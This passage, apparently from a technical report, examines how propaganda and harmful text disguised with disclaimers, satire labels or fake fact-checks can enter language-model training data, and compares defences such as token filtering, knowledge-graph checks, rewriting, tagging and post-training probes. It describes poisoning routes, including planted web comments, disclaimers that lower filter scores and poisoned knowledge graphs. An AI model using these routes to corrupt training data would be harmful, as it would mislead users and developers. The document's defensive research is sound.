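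The best evidence that plain propaganda can get into a model through training is still the Atlantic Council's test, in which a Llama base model completed an RT article almost word for word. That result supports the first three conditions, but it doesn't show that the propaganda survives post-training, and the article had no disclaimer.

### The NPR and NewsGuard test

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is a more encouraging audit that compares chatbots with ordinary search engines. NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

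An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the false story at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere in the text and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time. For example, all six rejected the premise that Ukraine had bombed one of its own historic monasteries, which Russia had in fact shelled.

NPR also tested the AI summaries that appear above search results. These don't appear for every question.

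| Product | Questions with an AI answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six chatbots | All 30 | Debunked about three-quarters on average |
| Google's AI Overview | 27 | Debunked most |
| DuckDuckGo's summaries | Fewer than Google, more than Bing | Between Google and Bing |
| Bing's summaries | Under half | Failed to debunk most |

NPR then compared how often each kind of product left a false story entirely unchallenged. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, and AI summaries failed more often. The sample is small, especially for Bing, which produced fewer than 15 summaries. Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use, and that many of the answers counted as failures contained helpful context and links.

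NPR's result is closer to NewsGuard's than the headlines suggest. Chatbots failed to debunk about a quarter of the false stories in NPR's test, and NewsGuard's January audit found a failure rate of just over 28%. The two tests used different stories and somewhat different standards, but their findings about chatbot behavior seem similar. NPR found the result reassuring largely because it compared chatbots with search engines, which also make mistakes.

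Some of the failed answers included disclaimers. When asked about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the French magazine Le Point. Le Point had published no such report, and the story came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI did add that it couldn't find official confirmation, but not until the sixth paragraph, so a user who stopped reading earlier would have seen the false claim without the disclaimer. NPR did not count this as a debunk. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing but doubted that they excuse an answer that repeats disinformation first.

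The sources a chatbot finds may affect how well it debunks false stories. State-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to debunk a story than in those where it succeeded. This is only a correlation, and an obscure story could cause both problems by leaving Claude with few reliable sources to cite. But the petition in Taiwan that misled DeepSeek and Copilot did not mislead ChatGPT, which warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. This shows that a model can find propaganda, identify its source and reject it.

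None of this supports any of the four conditions, because the false stories were recent and every chatbot could search for them. It also offers little reassurance about training, since a model could learn a false claim during pretraining and still answer correctly by finding a fact-check.

NPR does mention one finding that may reflect training. In a study in Nature, researchers asked chatbots about China's government and leaders in Chinese and English, and the answers in Chinese were more positive. They found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. State control of the press could cause this by changing what text exists in a language, without anyone trying to poison a model. If training is the cause, the finding supports all four conditions for ordinary state media. But it involves general attitudes rather than a chosen false claim, and the propaganda doesn't need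 a disclaimer to get past a filter.

### Whether debunking corrects the answers

Publishing a fact-check ought to help chatbots, since they do better when they can find reliable sources. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, questioned chatbots about false claims and misleading images before and after it published articles on them. In an analysis published on 28 August 2026, it reported 39 chatbot errors.

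Full Fact's list of later mistakes has only six entries, far fewer than its list of earlier ones. Four claims allow a comparison of which models gave wrong answers before and after:

| False claim | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| A fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission was real | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok, ChatGPT | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| A fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant was real | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok, ChatGPT | Grok |
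| A video of a march in September 2025 showed one in May 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| An AI-generated video of a cost of living protest was real | Grok | Grok |

Wrong answers on these claims fell from 12 to 5. These are the claims that at least one model still got wrong, so the fact-checks look less effective here than they do across the complete list.

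The fact-checks may not explain all of the improvement, because chatbots often answer the same question differently. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated identical prompts, Gemini's answers differed on whether they supported disinformation in an average of 17% of cases. Some of the errors might therefore have disappeared even if Full Fact had published nothing. To measure the effect of a fact-check properly, Full Fact would need to ask each question many times and compare the results with those for similar claims it had not yet debunked.

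Debunking also doesn't prevent new mistakes on the same subject. Grok attributed an invented remark about Britain to Zohran Mamdani. After Full Fact wrote about the remark, Grok denied that Mamdani was mayor of New York.

Most of the errors Full Fact lists involve images and video, which may make them harder to correct. Even when an article debunks a fake picture, the chatbot still has to connect the article to the picture a user has uploaded. Some models mistook clips from a television drama and a video game for real footage. This resembles the loss of a fiction label in text, since a short clip often lacks the titles and credits that identify it as fiction. But these errors came from interpreting images, so they don't show that a fiction label would get harmful text past a training filter.

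Where answers improved soon after publication, retrieval is a more likely reason than training, because developers don't usually retrain a model within days of a new article. Full Fact's results therefore don't support any of the four conditions, and they don't show whether a fact-check would correct a false claim that a model learned in pretraining.

According to NPR, Wack and other researchers found that including fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers about false claims. If so, developers have another reason to keep fact-checks that quote propaganda.

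## Choosing ways to detect and handle disguised text

A developer can look for disguised text before training, rewrite or tag it instead of deleting it, or test the finished model for signs that some of it got through. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from ordinary harmful text, so a developer has to infer partly from how they work whether they would help against disclaimers.

### Scoring a page without its disclaimer

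A developer can split a page into passages and have the filter score each one separately, then use software to delete any disclaimer, meaning a sentence that tells readers not to believe or follow the rest, and score the passages again. If the harm score rises sharply the second time, the disclaimer was helping the page to pass, and the developer can send the page for a closer check.

Splitting a document clearly stops its harmless passages from diluting a harmful one. There is less evidence for deleting disclaimers, so a developer should first run the matched-pair audit described earlier to see whether disclaimers change the filter's decisions.

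Scoring pages with a classifier takes relatively little compute. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, ran a small safety classifier over a pool of 1.15 trillion tokens in about 579 GPU-hours. At that rate, scoring all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb would take about 7,500 GPU-hours, far less than training a large model on them. Only pages with a disclaimer need a second score.

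This method misses disguises that don't come in separate sentences. A story's only label may be the section of the website where it appears. A fake fact-check uses its label to make the false claim, so deleting the label would garble the claim. The method also gives real fact-checks worse scores, because without their rebuttals they look like the misinformation they quote. A jump in the score for a claim should therefore only lead to a closer check. The developer can use the worse score for instructions, since the author's attitude doesn't change what the model learns.

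### Removing single tokens

A model can also learn from harmful text that makes up only a small part of a harmless document. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English pages that contained only occasional French phrases. Rathi and Radford use this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* to argue for filtering tokens instead of whole documents.

Researchers tried to train models with little knowledge of medicine but a working knowledge of biology, as a safe stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge. A small classifier scored each token using the words on both sides of it. During training, the researchers either kept the medical tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a blank marker.

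Blanking the tokens worked best. With this method, the largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had the same effect as cutting computing power about thirtyfold. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects.

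Blanking tokens made the model easier to train to refuse medical questions, although a model that has never seen a subject might be expected to be harder to train this way. After refusal training, the model with blanked tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

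This method would blank out the technical details on the page about growing a virus and leave the warning. Developers already do something similar with personal data. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, describes scrubbing sensitive personal details from all the pretraining text.

The classifier uses the surrounding words to score each token, so a disclaimer could still lower the scores of tokens near it. Rathi and Radford did not test this. The method also identifies text by its subject, not by whether it is true, so it can't pick out the false parts of a propaganda article.

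### Checking claims against a knowledge graph

To judge whether a claim is true, software needs something to compare it with. A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as two things and the relationship between them, for example that a drug "may treat" a disease. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues used a knowledge graph to check medical text after their experiment with vaccine misinformation.

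The check has three steps:

1. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims from a passage and puts each into the graph's three-part form.
2. A smaller model finds the closest matching concepts and relationship in the graph, which holds 21,706 concepts and 416,302 facts taken from medical papers.
3. If the graph doesn't contain that combination, the software marks the claim as false.

The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful.

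An early version of the software ignored negation, which matters for disclaimers. It matched the true statement "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" to the claim that aspirin may treat it, and marked the statement as false because the graph doesn't contain that claim. Alber and colleagues added a step that detects "not" and similar negations, then reverses the verdict. For individual claims, this raised precision from 79.7% to 82.4% and lowered recall very slightly.

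A satire notice at the top of a page probably wouldn't affect this check, because the software tests the claims below it one at a time. This helps if the notice is a disguise. The check should also catch a fake fact-check that denies an established medical fact, because the graph contains that fact. But it might flag a genuine fact-check that states a myth in one sentence and rebuts it in the next.

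Alber and colleagues built the check for a model's answers, not for its training data. According to NYU Langone, it runs in near-real time on consumer-grade hardware. But the published version uses GPT-4 to extract claims, and running a model like that on trillions of tokens would be very expensive, so a developer could afford the check only for pages that a cheaper filter had already flagged.

The results also depend heavily on the graph. When the researchers tried another one, based on a large medical vocabulary that records few relationships between diseases and treatments, the check recognised only about 11% of true claims. News is even harder to check because a true report of yesterday's events won't be in any graph yet, so it would be marked as false along with the propaganda.

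An attacker could also try to poison the graph. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues) investigates this risk for graphs built from medical papers. The risk seems real, because bixonimania, the invented eye disease, got into a peer-reviewed journal without anyone trying to corrupt a graph.

### Using source and history

A disclaimer can't change where a page came from or when it appeared. Graf and colleagues propose using this kind of information in three defences against the comment attack described earlier, but they have not tested them.

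One option is to treat comments separately from the article above them. Text extraction software could remove the comments, or the developer could filter them by their own quality and age. This would stop a planted comment from passing the quality filter just because it sits below a respectable article. It would also lose useful discussion. DCLM's quality classifier learned what good text looks like partly from answers on a Reddit forum, so comments can be some of the best text on the web.

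Another option is to flag pages that let anyone post without an account, or to give them less weight in training. Graf and colleagues found that 3.4% of pages show comments and about 23% of those have an open form, so this would affect about 0.8% of pages. However, many attackers have their own websites, which this check wouldn't cover.

The last proposal is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as a higher risk. The developer needs at least two copies of the page, and the check misses text that was there from the start. If the developer trusts comments once they reach a certain age, an attacker could also post early and wait.

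Website owners could help by requiring accounts, limiting how quickly people can post, and using moderation tools that spot repeated comments. WordPress matters most because it accounts for nearly four-fifths of the open forms in Graf and colleagues' count, and its default settings allowed anonymous comments in their test. Changing those defaults might do more than any filter, but AI developers can't make that change.

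A developer can apply the same idea to whole collections of text. Alber and colleagues divided The Pile into "stable" parts, such as medical papers and court opinions, and "vulnerable" parts, such as Common Crawl and GitHub, where people can add text without organised checking. This is a sensible way to decide where to spend money on expensive filters, but developers shouldn't skip the stable parts, as the bixonimania citation shows.

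Source checks fail when someone copies the text elsewhere, as happened with The Onion's article about eating rocks. These checks matter more for languages with little text online. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker could more easily produce a large share of the available text in such a language, and a developer has fewer reliable pages to counter it.

### Why most flags will be wrong

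Disguised documents are probably rare, and this makes even a good detector look bad. Suppose that 1,000 out of 10 million documents are disguised. A detector with 95% recall finds 950 of them. If it also flags 1% of the 9,999,000 harmless documents, it adds 99,990 false positives:

950 ÷ (950 + 99,990) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than 1 in 100 flags is correct, although the detector is right about 99% of the time.

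This may be acceptable if the developer deletes everything flagged, because that removes only 1% of the text. It is a bigger problem if people have to read the flagged documents. At two minutes each, 100,940 documents would take about 3,400 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. The web part of Dolma 3 draws on about 315 times as many documents.

A second stage can check only the flagged documents, so it can use a slower and better method. The table shows what different second stages would achieve.

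| Second stage | Disguised documents flagged | Harmless documents flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| 80% recall, 10% false positives | 760 | 9,999 | 7% |
| 95% recall, 1% false positives | 903 | 1,000 | 47% |
| 90% recall, 0.1% false positives | 855 | 100 | 90% |

After the first stage, about 105 harmless documents remain for every disguised one. For half of the final flags to be correct, the second stage must flag disguised documents at about 105 times the rate for harmless ones. For 90% to be correct, it must flag disguised documents at nearly 950 times the rate for harmless ones.

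The second stage is hard to get right because the harmless documents that reach it already look suspicious. If both stages rely on the same cues, they will make the same mistakes. A second stage that checks something different, such as the page's source or whether its claims are true, should help more than a larger classifier trained on the same labels.

Minder and colleagues ran into the base-rate problem with real web text. Their classifier rated documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). When Claude Opus 4.6 re-rated a sample of 975 documents that had scored 5, it rated 2.7% as severe and 61% as harmless. Typical mistakes included computer code, spam, records of who owns a web address, and safety data sheets. Safety data sheets consist largely of warnings about hazardous substances, so the classifier was flagging text meant to prevent harm.

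The re-rating may be unreliable because a model did it, and language models' judgments of the defects in Poison Fountain's text agreed poorly with those of human annotators. The re-rating also covered only documents that scored at least 3, so it doesn't measure how many harmful documents the classifier missed.

A second stage can also throw away correct flags. In the bottom row of the table, the two stages together miss 145 of the 1,000 disguised documents, compared with 50 for the first stage alone. In an extreme case, Anthropic's researchers added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step and their weapons filter stopped working. If a payload must not get through, a developer may do better to use the first stage alone and accept the false positives.

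### Rewriting instead of deleting

If most flagged documents are harmless, deleting them wastes usable text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) kept much of the information by rewriting pages instead. They scored web pages from 0 to 5 for harm and had Llama 3.1 8B turn those that scored 1 to 3 into formats such as podcasts and classroom lessons. One page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child.

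They turned the worst pages, which scored 4 or 5, into conversations where an assistant refuses a harmful request, and into educational articles about why such requests are wrong. They then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after safety training and then harmless training on maths problems.

| Pretraining text | Complied with harmful requests |
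|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal conversations also added | 25.1% |
| Moral education also added | 20.0% |

Strict filtering alone made the models more willing to comply. This doesn't contradict the biology results from O'Brien and colleagues, who measured dangerous knowledge rather than willingness to help.

Before the maths training, all the models almost always refused. They differed only afterwards, so a developer who tested them straight after safety training would have seen no benefit from the rewriting.

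Timing may also matter. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that adding this kind of data at the start of pretraining, or a fifth of the way through, worked better than adding it later.

Rewriting dangerous procedures is risky because it is meant to preserve the facts. A rewriter that turned the virus page into a classroom lesson could keep every step and explain it more clearly. Maini and colleagues did not test how much technical detail remained after rewriting.

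### How rewriting loses the disclaimer

Rewriting software often works on one piece of a page at a time. In the rewriting test by Graf and colleagues, the pieces had at most 225 words, and the model rewrote each one in the style of Wikipedia. If a satire notice is in the first piece and a false claim is in the fourth, the model rewrites the fourth without the notice and turns the joke into a plain encyclopedic statement.

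The notice may still be at the top of the rewritten page, but a long page may get split again before training. Either way, the claim looks more reliable than it did on the original page.

Rewriting can also remove the question-and-answer format. About two-thirds of the claims that Graf and colleagues planted survived rewriting, but only 34.3% of the pages kept both the claim and the format. A filter that looked for the format after rewriting would miss about half of the surviving claims.

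Maini and colleagues set a better standard by asking for every sentence to be safe when read alone. They also told the rewriter to put a disclaimer before sensitive ideas and explain why they could mislead. If the rewriter follows these instructions, "geologists recommend eating rocks" becomes something like "a satirical article joked that geologists recommend eating rocks", and the label can be separated from the claim only by cutting the sentence.

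The rewriter needs the whole page, or at least a note of any disclaimer elsewhere on it. The developer should also run the safety filter both before and after rewriting, because a page that passes in its original form may fail once rewritten. Neither precaution helps if the page has no disclaimer, as with The Onion's articles.

### Tagging instead of deleting

A developer can also keep the text and tag it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored every sentence with a classifier and put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it. After training, they began each output with the "good" tag. In small models, this reduced the average toxicity score of the output from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

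Tags on individual sentences worked much better than tags on larger units. This is encouraging for disguised text, since a sentence-level tag can separate harmful text from the disclaimer next to it. The comparison method, ordinary filtering, used the average score of the whole document, so a disclaimer could have diluted the harmful text's effect on that score.

Tags worked here, although "this is false" labels had little effect in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues. One likely reason is that the developer also uses the tag after training. Starting with "good" prompts the model to produce that kind of text. A satire notice on a web page is absent when a user later asks a question, so nothing prompts the model to treat the claim as a joke.

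Maini and colleagues instead inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe text, making up 5% of its length, and never in safe text. As the finished model wrote an answer, software repeatedly looked one token ahead and discarded the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the tag. Compliance after the maths training fell to about 8% when the researchers included the tags in pretraining, compared with about 30% when they added them only during fine-tuning.

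Tags have two serious weaknesses against disguised text. The model still learns the payload, so someone with a copy of the model can ask for text with the "bad" tag. And if a disclaimer causes the classifier to misjudge the payload, the payload gets the "good" tag, which is worse than having no tag.

Minder and colleagues go further and insert a short first-person reflection into the document, written by a language model that has a written set of values and has read the text up to a random point. The researchers did this for every document that scored at least 3 for harm and for an equal amount of harmless text. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens.

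The models with reflections were better at resisting attempts to get harmful answers than a model trained without the harmful documents. Adding reflections only near the end of pretraining was enough to produce this improvement. Adding them from the beginning also improved the models' choices in moral dilemmas that the training hadn't covered. The benefits shrank when the later assistant training didn't match the character in the reflections.

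Here a false positive does little harm, because the harmless document stays in the training data and only gains a comment, or reflection, of about 53 tokens. All the reflections together added only 0.55% to the training text, though writing them took about 13,000 GPU-hours. But a reflection covers only the text before it. If the software inserts one between a disclaimer and the harmful text that follows, the model writing the reflection may praise the author's caution.

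Minder and colleagues also added 60,000 test documents to their data to study poisoning and false beliefs. Some contained backdoor triggers and others described fictional science, and the share with reflections attached varied. The team did not run those experiments but released the documents, so other researchers could use them to test whether reflections stop a model from learning false claims as fact.

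### Checking the finished model

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) showed that some poisoning survives both filtering and paraphrasing, so a developer also has to test the model after training.

The most direct test is to check the model for the planted belief. Graf and colleagues wrote pairs of statements that were identical except for two swapped company names, then measured which version the model assigned a higher probability. This works on base models, which may not answer questions sensibly. For propaganda, a developer could compare the probabilities of a false account of an event and a true one of similar length and style.

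Clean models in their experiment favoured the attacker's company between 51% and 57% of the time, so a result slightly above 50% isn't evidence of poisoning. The developer needs a comparison, such as an older model trained before the propaganda appeared. The test also needs enough questions. For a result near 50%, the margin of error is roughly:

Margin in percentage points ≈ 98 ÷ √number of questions

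The margin of error is about 22 percentage points with 20 questions and about 5 with 400. The search tool must be off, and some prompts should include the kind of disclaimer that the planted text carried, in case the disclaimer acts as a trigger.

This method finds only beliefs that someone thought to test. Fact-checkers' lists of current false stories are a good place to start, but they won't include an attack that nobody has noticed.

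Persona vectors may help to find changes in a model's character, which matter most for stories about harmful conduct. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as humour. A developer could use one to measure how strongly an unwanted trait is present in a new model, even if the model's answers to test questions look normal.

Checking for traits with persona vectors may be hard early in training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took vectors from successive versions of a base model and applied them to a finished assistant. For one trait, vectors from versions trained on up to 1.25 trillion tokens had no significant effect on the assistant, while those from versions trained on 2.97 trillion or more did. A developer who checked for that trait in the first fifth of pretraining might therefore have found nothing. Persona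 vectors are also unlikely to reveal a single false belief, because they describe traits.

When a test turns up a suspicious answer, the developer will want to know which documents caused it. The easy way to find them is to search the training data for the answer's wording. Maini and colleagues used a search tool called Infini-gram to count harmful phrases in their data, and the same kind of tool could find these documents. The search fails if the model has rephrased what it learned or if the document was rewritten before training.

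Influence functions, an alternative that takes more compute, estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output without retraining the model. In earlier work that Rathi and Radford describe, influence varied a lot between tokens in the same document. A text can also affect a model's ability without directly containing the relevant knowledge. An honest page with a similar disclaimer could therefore rank above the attacker's page, so a high score is a reason to inspect a document but doesn't prove that it was hostile.

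If a developer finds the documents only after training, the model still has to be repaired. Alber and colleagues tried telling poisoned medical models to follow the best evidence, giving them relevant research abstracts, and training them further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these methods significantly reduced harmful output. Their models hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so a modern assistant might respond better to the first two methods. If repair fails, the developer may have to remove the documents and train again, which is far more expensive than filtering them out before the first training run.

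### Matching the treatment to the payload

Dangerous procedures justify strict removal. The filter should ignore disclaimers, because a warning does little to stop a model from learning the steps. It should also score each document by its worst passage and use a low threshold for removal. Rewriting and tagging are poor substitutes, since a model can still learn the procedure from rewritten or tagged text.

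In the biology experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, this kind of filter removed roughly 5% to 9% of the documents, depending on the version, and most of them probably had some legitimate use. Blanking tokens could save much of the harmless text in those documents. A strict filter would remove more legitimate text on a subject such as hacking, where defenders and criminals write much of the same code.

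Filters for propaganda need to check context and source, because removing pages by subject would also remove honest reporting. A developer can exclude known propaganda networks, filter comments separately and check claims only on flagged pages. State media of all kinds make up well under 1% of FineWeb's English pages, so even excluding all of them would remove little text, though some of it is accurate news that may be hard to find elsewhere. Removing comments would affect about 3.4% of pages. It would leave articles intact, but on forums it would remove the main content.

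The developer should keep genuine fact-checks even if this lets in a few fake ones. Accurate text on the same subject can counteract a false belief, so adding reliable coverage may protect a model better than removing another thousand doubtful pages. Adding coverage doesn't require discarding any text, but the developer may have to pay for it, since many independent publishers now block crawlers.

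Fiction needs only light treatment. Removing every story about crime or deception would remove a large part of literature, and the results from Maini and colleagues suggest it could make a model behave worse. A developer worried about stories in which AI systems misbehave can add reflections to them, which keeps all the text and makes the training data slightly longer. If a story contains working instructions for something dangerous, the developer should remove those instructions, just as if they had appeared in a manual.
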